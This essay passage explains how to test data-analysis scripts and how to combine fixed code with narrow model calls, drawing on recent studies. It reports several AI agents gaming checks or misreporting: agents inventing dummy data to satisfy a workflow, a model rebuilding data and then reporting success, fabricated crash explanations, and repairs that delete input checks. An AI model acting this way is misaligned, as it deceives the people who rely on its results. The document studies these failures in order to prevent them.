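| Orders on the first and last day dropped | miss | catch, if twelve months must add up to the year | catch, if the test has an order on such a day | catch, unless it has the same fault | catch, if the reader notices the `<` |
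| Refund month that nobody chose | miss | miss | miss, because there is no agreed answer | catch, if it makes the other choice | catch, if the reader asks about refunds |
| Default totals after a crash | miss | catch | catch, if the test uses a missing file | catch, when the crash occurs | catch |
| Refunds exported as positive amounts | catch | catch, with a figure from outside the file | miss | miss, if it also adds the amounts | miss, if the review came before the change |

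Input checks test whether a new file has the form that the code expects. For the revenue script, two conditions would make two of the silent changes loud:

```python
def check(row):
    if row["type"] not in {"sale", "refund"}:
        raise ValueError("unknown type: " + row["type"])
    if (row["type"] == "refund") != (Decimal(row["amount"]) < 0):
        raise ValueError("wrong sign in order " + row["order"])
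```

The first stops the script at a cancelled order and the second at a positive refund. A limit on order size could catch the change to cents, but not a switch from dollars to euros, which changes the amounts too little. Input checks can't detect a mistake in the calculation. They also have to be outside the `try` block shown earlier, or the code would replace their error message with the default totals.

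Reconciliation compares what went into a calculation with what came out. The amounts in the March file total 760 dollars, and the script removes a 200-dollar duplicate, so 560 should remain. A script that drops the blank region returns 470, and the comparison reveals the missing 90 dollars. Counts can be checked the same way. If the eye-clinic scripts had printed how many eyes each condition excluded, a reviewer could have asked about the 184. Wu and colleagues recommend checking the number of rows after splitting the follow-up, which would have exposed the 83,088.

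But a total from the same file can't show that the meaning of its amounts has changed. With positive refunds, the amounts add up to 980, and subtracting the duplicate gives 780, which is what the script reports. The firm needs to compare the script's total with an outside figure, such as the payments it received. Fees and delays make the two differ slightly even when the script is right, so the firm has to allow a margin. Adding a refund instead of subtracting it changes the total by twice the refund, so if the firm allows a difference of 5%, it will catch this fault only in months when refunds exceed about 2.5% of revenue.

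A known-answer test, such as the one with March's orders, can catch only errors that affect the cases in it. The March test would have caught the strict inequality if it had included an order on the 1st or the 31st. The most useful rows are those at a boundary, with a blank, or with an unusual combination such as two equal refunds. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on neuroscience data and found that they rarely failed with a simple crash and that many of their mistakes looked reasonable. It suggests that people who publish a dataset should also publish the statistics a correct analysis would give.

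A predictive script can be tested on data where the known answer is that there is nothing to find. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues alter the data to see whether an agent can tell a real pattern from noise. A simple version of this test shuffles the column that shows which orders customers returned. Accuracy should then fall to the level of guessing, and if it doesn't, the script is probably using the test answers somewhere. The test would miss the leak from duplicates, because shuffling gives the two copies of an order unrelated answers, so memorising one no longer helps with the other.

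Independent re-implementation checks the script against a second program written from the rule alone. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write such programs for 48 social-science papers from only the methods descriptions and the original data, then compared the results with the published ones cell by cell. The agents largely reproduced the published results, although success varied considerably with the model and the paper. This suggests that models can often write a useful second program from a good description.

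A second program is a more useful check when a different model writes it, preferably with testing on files that contain boundary cases. In the eye-clinic study, seven of the nine runs that wrote their own plan included 5,794 eyes and two included 5,978, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong number. Comparing a Chat run with a Code run would have shown no difference, but comparing either with one of the first two Cowork runs would have revealed the discrepancy, and someone could then have traced it to the inequality.

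Expert review is the main defence against a rule that is wrong for reasons outside the data. *GenoMAS* (2025), a paper on agents that write programs to prepare genetic data, describes a test of a biomedical agent called Biomni on data about portal hypertension, high blood pressure in the vein that leads to the liver. Biomni's code counted patients with cirrhosis as healthy controls, although cirrhosis causes about 90% of portal hypertension cases in Western countries. It produced 18 cases and 36 controls instead of the correct 40 and 14. Both splits add up to 54, so a reconciliation total would not have revealed the error, but a liver specialist would probably have noticed it at once. The developers of a competing system ran this test, using an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

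The expert should read the code as well as the plan, because Wu and colleagues found that the code could be wrong even when the plan was accurate. They recommend checking the formula, the conditions for including cases and the structure of the data, but warn that this takes much of the time the agent saves. Experts also make mistakes, as the flaws in the published reference analysis show. An accountant and a programmer could read a script as short as the firm's together in an hour, and would not need to reread it until the code or the rule changed.

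Input checks and reconciliation totals, however, have to run every month, because the export can change without anyone at the firm knowing. When one fails, the script stops, and the firm has no revenue figure until someone works out whether the file or the code needs to change.

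## Combining fixed code with model calls

When an input check stops the revenue script, a model can help find the cause without taking over the report. Models are also useful for steps that are hard to code, such as reading a note about a refund. There are several ways to combine fixed code with a model.

### From script to agent

A bounded model call is a step in fixed code that sends a model one narrow question and accepts only answers in a set format. The code controls when the call happens, what text the model receives and what happens after each possible answer. Alternatively, the model can interpret a user's question, and fixed code then runs a program that people have already reviewed. A script can also run without a model and call a model only when a check fails.

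| Arrangement | What is still open at run time | What a model can still fabricate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | nothing | nothing new, though the code may contain an invented value |
| Fixed code with bounded calls | the answers to the narrow questions | an answer of the right form that the text doesn't support |
| Reviewed programs | what the user's question means | a condition the user never gave, such as a date range |
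| Model called when a check fails | how to handle the failed case | values, or code that produces them, for that case |
| Agent | the method, the code and the wording | any figure or event |

In all but the last row, the table assumes that code, not a model, puts the figure into the report.

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) sorts the steps of a task by what they can output. Code can carry out a calculation, and tests can check it. When a model chooses from a list, code can reject any answer that isn't on the list, but if the model writes free text, code can check little more than the format.

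One test of combining fixed code with model calls used three kinds of task in a set of simulated apps. A model turned records of an agent's successful runs into fixed programs. Removing all songs released before a certain year needed no model calls, because code could extract the year from the request. Following the artists in a genre needed one call, to match the request to a genre in the app. Changing an alarm needed two, one to choose the wake-up or bedtime alarm and one to choose earlier or later. The programs handled all 30 new cases correctly, and the agent handled 29. The new cases had different data but used instructions that also appeared in the records, so they didn't test unfamiliar requests.

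### Reading a refund note

Suppose the firm sometimes refunds a delivery charge. It records delivery income elsewhere, so these refunds shouldn't lower its revenue from goods. The export marks refunds for delivery and for goods alike as "refund", and only a free-text note gives the reason. In March, row 6 has the note "Too small, sent back." and row 8 has "Parcel came late and one mug was cracked. Paid her back for the mug." Both refunds are for goods, so March revenue is still 560 dollars.

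A script that searched for words such as "parcel" or "late" would misclassify row 8. A bounded call can ask a model instead:

```python
ANSWERS = {"goods", "delivery", "unclear"}

def refund_kind(note):
    if not note.strip():
        raise ValueError("refund without a note")
    answer = ask_model(QUESTION, note)
    if answer not in ANSWERS:
        raise ValueError("unexpected answer: " + answer)
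    if answer == "unclear":
        raise ValueError("a person must read: " + note)
    return answer
```

The script then leaves out every refund for which the function returns "delivery". If the model gives the wrong answer for row 8, the error reaches the total like this:

1. The model answers "delivery", which is on the list, so the code accepts it.
2. The script leaves out the refund of 50 dollars.
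3. North's revenue rises from 220 to 270.
4. The firm's total rises from 560 to 610.

The input checks pass because nothing is wrong with the file. A reconciliation also passes, because the 610 dollars the script counted, minus the 50-dollar refund it set aside, equals the 560 dollars that should remain after it removes the duplicate sale.

This is a mistake because the model misread a real note. If it had answered "delivery" for a blank note, it would have fabricated a reason. The function prevents that by not calling the model when the note is blank.

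The bounded call also limits how wrong the total can be. The model only decides whether each refund counts, so with two refunds the script can report only 560, 610, 620 or 670, or stop. An agent could report any number, and so could the script if it asked the model for each refund's amount without checking the answer against the note.

If the model misreads 1% of notes and the firm pays 40 refunds a month, about a third of months will have at least one misread note (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%). The report could therefore list the refunds it left out, with their notes, for an employee to read. That would reveal the error in row 8, but not a delivery refund that the model had classified as goods, so the employee should also read some of the refunds it included. If the firm saves each answer with its note, it can recalculate March's total later without running the model again.

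### Function calls and invoices

In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of fixed code and examined where it needs bounded model calls. In their system, a person describes a workflow in a structured file. Tested templates supply the routine parts, such as database access, and a model (Claude Opus 4.5) writes only short functions of 20 to 50 lines. The code must then pass a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison with known correct outputs. If it fails, the model receives the errors and tries again.

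The first experiment used 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Each task gives a request in plain language, and the system has to pick the right function and fill in its parameters. The method succeeded on 384 tasks (96%). In the other 16, the code ran but gave wrong values. Comparing the outputs with known correct answers caught these errors before deployment; they would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

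Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, and running it took none. Asking the model directly took 552 tokens per request. After n requests, direct calls have used 552n tokens, so the two methods cost the same when

n = 9,600 / 552 ≈ 17.4.

The code is therefore cheaper from the 18th request on. After 1,000 requests, direct calls have used 57 times as many tokens.

This calculation assumes that one piece of code serves all of those requests. If every request needed its own function, writing code would cost about 17 times as much as asking the model directly. The calculation also leaves out the work of describing the task, preparing correct outputs and reviewing the code. Trooskens and colleagues put the cost of a million direct calls at $21,500, or about two cents each. If an employee's time costs $40 an hour, the firm would need nearly 1,900 requests to recover the cost of one hour of that work.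 For a monthly report, the reason to write a script has to be reliability, because the token savings are too small to justify the work.

The second experiment used 5,680 invoices, many of them badly scanned, from hundreds of suppliers. The systems had to extract the individual line items and key fields such as the date and the total.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Median time |
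|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching code, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Fixed code with bounded calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2,695 ms |
| Direct model call | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6,339 ms |

Pattern-matching did worst on customer names (10.1%) and amounts of money (9.2%). The paper says pattern-matching trailed by 80 percentage points on key fields, but the difference between 80.0 and 20.3 is about 60. A firm with five suppliers whose invoice layouts never change could probably write much better patterns.

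Bounded calls and direct calls both extracted one in five key fields incorrectly. Bounded calls were faster on a typical invoice, but about 10% of invoices needed retries, one of which took three minutes, and this raised the average time to more than ten seconds.

The code checks each answer's format and calls the model again if the format is wrong. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that this check can't detect an invented value. An invoice total of 1,250.00 has a valid format even if the correct total is 1,520.00. Five of the nine authors work for XY.AI Labs, a company in this business, so an independent test would be valuable.

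In one of the paper's examples, from health insurance, a decision can depend on a single answer from a model. The model reads a patient's chart and extracts four facts, which fixed code uses to approve or refuse a drug. If the model reports a blood-sugar value outside a plausible range, the code sends the case to a person, but if it reports that the patient has type 2 diabetes, the code approves the drug. The model could report this wrongly because the chart mentions a mother's diabetes, and no range check can catch that error. The specification also calls for a check that the patient's body mass index is between 10 and 100. The main workflow printed in the paper doesn't contain this check, although it may be in the extraction step that the workflow calls.

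### Choosing among reviewed programs

A bounded call can also come at the start of an analysis. Suppose a manager asks, "How much did we make in North in March?" A model turns this into a structured request with a measure, a region and a month. Fixed code looks up which reviewed program handles such requests and runs it. If no program does, the code displays a message saying so or a request for clarification.

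In this arrangement the model can't change how the program calculates revenue, but it can misunderstand the question. If it takes "make" to mean sales before refunds, the manager gets 270 dollars instead of 220. The program calculates both numbers correctly. The manager can notice the misunderstanding if the report labels the number, for example "North, March 2026, sales before refunds".

*From Question to Evidence* (Bray, Green and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with agents that wrote their own database queries, using 11 questions about made-up manufacturing records, such as how many approved temperature problems had occurred in the previous week. To pass, a result had to have the right number, meaning and supporting records on five versions of the data. The reviewed programs passed all 110 runs, and the agents passed none of their 330.

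The test's design limits what the comparison shows. Every question had a reviewed program written for it, so the test didn't measure how often real users ask questions that no program covers. Half of the 110 runs used no model, because the researchers supplied the structured request. The other half repeated the same 11 questions five times each, so they are weak evidence of how well the model interprets unfamiliar wording.

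The agents were also small models, with eight billion parameters, and could make at most eight tool calls. Only 55 of their runs returned a final query. In five of these, the agent found the correct count of 17 in the first version of the data but mislabelled the supporting records, and its query returned nothing when no records matched. Larger models would probably do much better, as Bray and colleagues acknowledge.

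### Fixed steps with new code inside

An analysis whose steps run in a fixed order can still give different results each time if an agent writes new code for each step. In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025), Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues measured the Higgs boson using Snakemake, a program that runs steps in a set order. At each step an agent wrote Python code, ran it and tried to fix any errors. The outputs varied between runs, even at temperature zero.

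The team tested three stages separately with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running 219 trials of each. Preparing the data succeeded in 58% of trials, separating signal from background in 88%, and sorting the events into categories in 74%. If success at each stage were independent of the others, about 38% of complete analyses would succeed at all three stages.

In 23 of the 175 failures, the main problem was dummy data created by the agent. A Snakemake rule specifies which files a step reads and writes, and a file of invented data can satisfy it. The physicists could instead have saved the code from a successful trial, had somebody check it, and then used Snakemake to run it.

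*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by engineers at Alibaba that fixes more of the process. An expert writes the whole procedure as code, which calls a model only for narrow jobs such as summarising an error log. On tau-bench, the set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 77.0% of retail tasks this way, compared with 69.2% as an ordinary tool-using agent. It completed 56.0% of airline tasks with the system and 46.0% as an ordinary agent.

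A revised version of the paper tests the system on trip planning. The system produced an acceptable plan in 35.56% of cases, compared with 18.00% for a competing multi-agent system using the same model. Even with a fixed procedure, nearly two-thirds of the plans failed.

Alibaba also uses the system to investigate software crashes. One workflow looks for the code change that caused a crash, and a guard prevents it from drafting a report if it finds no candidate. When Qiu and colleagues removed this guard, the workflow attributed the crash to a file that didn't exist. Another workflow, which lacked a similar guard, received empty data and fabricated an explanation for a memory problem. Both workflows had a fixed order of steps, but the model fabricated answers because the code let it continue without evidence.

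Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose a general rule for placing such checks. An agent may work in any way as long as its work has no outside effect. Before the result is accepted, it must pass a check whose criteria people set in advance and the agent can't change. This approach suits tasks where checking a result is much easier than producing it. If a result is hard to check and its effects are irreversible, they recommend requiring human approval or not using a model at run time.

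By that rule, the firm could let an agent draft a chart, because an employee can look at it before anyone uses it. It is harder to justify letting an agent calculate April's revenue, because checking the total takes nearly as much work as calculating it. If the total is wrong and the firm has already paid bonuses based on it, the firm may not get the money back. Mandl and colleagues haven't tested their proposal, and they note that a check covers only the properties somebody thought to include.

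### Moving a workflow into code

Will Larson's *Building an internal agent* describes a small case at the company Imprint, where programmers posted links to code changes in a chat channel for colleagues to review. Larson wanted software to mark the changes that no longer needed review. An agent read the last ten messages, looked up the status of each change on GitHub and added a "merged" symbol where appropriate.

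The agent usually got this right. But it sometimes marked a change as merged when it hadn't been, and then nobody reviewed it, so people could no longer rely on the symbol. Larson doesn't say how often the agent made this mistake.

GitHub records whether a change has been merged, so checking this needs no judgement. Larson's team added the option of running a workflow as a Python script, which programmers review like any other code. The script can use the same tools as the agent and call a model where useful. According to Larson, Claude Code can almost always turn the agent's written instructions into a working script on the first attempt. The team still starts every workflow with an agent and rewrites it as a script only if the agent is too slow or unreliable.

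Starting with an agent lets a firm see what a task involves before it pays for a script. But a few successful runs may not show which details change from case to case. When García-Carrasco and colleagues wrote programs from the record of a single run, the alarm program handled four of ten new cases and the song program handled two. The model had treated details of the one example, such as which direction to move the alarm, as part of the procedure. When the programs were written from three examples, both handled all ten cases.

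*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) gives rules for this transition, drawn from a system that handles faults in Microsoft's cloud network. A workflow moves from an agent to fixed steps with bounded model calls after at least ten successful runs, if at least 90% of runs took the same actions. It moves to code without a model after 50 more successful runs, if the model's classifications were at least 99% consistent and a person has reviewed the code. Over eight months, the share of cases handled without a model rose from zero to about 45%, and the cost per case fell by more than 70%.

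Meeting these thresholds is weak evidence of accuracy. By the calculation used earlier for clean trials, 50 successes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. A model can also give the same wrong classification every time, so the human review has to check whether the answers are right.

The available evidence doesn't justify turning some workflows into scripts. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a system that turns records of agent runs into mostly fixed workflows. The system did not convert one task because the records didn't make clear how to carry out an irreversible action. The workflow for another task, which involved requests for money, passed 15 of 21 tests.

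### Tasks that resist fixed code

Free text, such as the refund notes, is the clearest case for using a model, because people can describe a cracked mug in too many ways for a list of rules to cover. Sometimes the firm can avoid needing a model by changing how it collects data. If the shop software offered a menu with "goods" and "delivery", the script could read the choice directly, although employees might still pick the wrong option.

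Unfamiliar layouts are difficult for fixed code because it must specify where to find each value. A script written for one supplier's invoices may fail on another's or, worse, record the order number as the total. A bounded model call can handle a new layout at first. If that layout keeps appearing, the firm can write code for it and keep using the model for other unfamiliar layouts.

*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to interpret requests. Its programs store values from earlier requests and call a model only when a new request doesn't match. In tests, stored values replaced 37 of 49 possible model calls of this kind. A stored value also gives the same result on every run, so an employee has to check it only once.

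One-off exploration is hard to script for a different reason, which is that nobody can say in advance which calculation will help. If South's revenue falls and a manager wants to know why, an agent might compare products, then customers, then delivery times, choosing each query based on the previous result. Bray and colleagues recommend agents when finding the method is part of the task.

An exploratory result can become a regular figure without anyone checking it. Suppose the agent reports that late deliveries caused most of South's refunds. Before the firm changes its courier, someone can recalculate that share from the orders file with a short script. If the manager then wants the figure every month, the firm can reuse the script.

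### Costs, speed and audit

Sabouri and colleagues compared two agents with a program that makes a few model calls. Each of the three systems ran 120 data-analysis tasks three times, using Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model.

| | Agent | Agent with written instructions | Program with bounded calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in all three runs | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Input tokens per run | 21,986 | 23,138 | 321 |
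| Time per run | 4.3 s | 4.4 s | 1.5 s |

Written instructions made the agent much more accurate but no cheaper, because the model still had to work through the task each time. Some of the remaining errors occurred because the agent added up daily values in text instead of using a tool. The tasks came from 12 templates with different values filled in, which favours programs written for those templates.

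The programs of García-Carrasco and colleagues ran about 76 times faster than the agent and cost far less per run. Each had to be used between 31 and 50 times to recover the cost of the agent's recorded runs and of writing the program. This break-even point is calculated as for *Compiled AI*, by dividing the upfront cost by the saving per run, but the upfront cost here is broader. For the song task, an upfront cost of 12.6 cents and a saving of 0.41 cents per run give about 31 runs. These amounts are tiny compared with an employee's wages, and at one report a month, 31 runs would take more than two and a half years.

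The time people spend writing the workflows matters more. Qiu and colleagues report that their workflow for employees' leave requests has 87 lines of code and their longest crash workflow has 332. Of 53 workflows that people wrote with an agent, more than 90% passed their checks within five rounds of conversation. Some of the rest had contradictory business rules, which somebody had to resolve before any code could follow them.

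The approaches also differ in maintenance. A set of reviewed programs needs a new program for each new kind of question. Code with bounded model calls needs its usual tests and a separate test of the model, for example on 300 refund notes that employees have already classified. The firm should repeat that test whenever it changes models, since a new model may classify borderline notes differently. A script that makes no model calls doesn't need this test and keeps running if the provider withdraws a model.

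An agent is the most flexible option but the hardest to audit. To check a year of its reports, an auditor may have to read twelve different programs. With bounded calls, the auditor reads one program and a list of notes with the model's answers. The March list has two entries, and anyone who reads it can easily see the error in row 8.

### Repair after a failed check

Suppose June's export lists refunds as positive amounts. The input check stops the script and names an order with the wrong sign. A model can help to repair the script as follows:

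1. The model receives the error message, the new file, the written rule and a copy of the script. It can't change the live script or its tests.
2. It looks for the cause and proposes new code, for example code that subtracts every refund whatever its sign.
3. Software runs the existing tests. It also runs the new code on a version of March's orders that an employee has converted to the new format, for which the total must still be 560.
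4. An employee reads the change and asks the maker of the shop software what the positive amounts mean.
5. If everything agrees, the employee approves the new version, and the firm saves it and runs it on June's orders.

The converted file is necessary because a bad repair can pass the old tests. The model could delete the input check or make the script skip every row that fails it. Either change would remove the error message and still give 560 on the original March file, where all refunds are negative. On the converted file, deleting the check gives 780 and skipping the refunds gives 670, so the test rejects both.

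An employee has to prepare that file, or at least check it. In an early experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, a model rebuilt some of the app's data from the records it had seen, ran its program on this copy and reported that the program worked. The researchers then added a rule that programs must read from the real system.

Asking the software maker matters because the file alone may not show what has changed. A positive refund could also mean that a customer returned a refund paid by mistake, in which case adding it would be right. A model can suggest this possibility, but only someone who knows how the export works can confirm it or rule it out.

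Several proposals for automatic repair have similar safeguards. *Grounded Inference* (2026) describes an agent that writes new code for reading changed data, runs it in isolation and checks the output against rules taken from documentation. In *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025), the agent works on a separate branch of the data, software tests the result, and an engineer reviews it before it replaces the original. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending known faults to fixed rules and using a model only when the diagnosis needs context. The paper doesn't test this design, so it gives no estimate of how often a model's repairs would be right.

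When a software update changed the format of a command's output, the fixed code in Microsoft's network system could no longer read it. The system automatically switched to a version that used a model to interpret the output, and returned to fixed code after a series of successful runs. Switching immediately makes sense when a network fault needs attention within minutes, but the firm preparing the revenue report can usually wait a day for someone to repair its script. If it can't, a model could produce June's total from the new file, and the firm could label that figure provisional until an employee has approved the repaired script.
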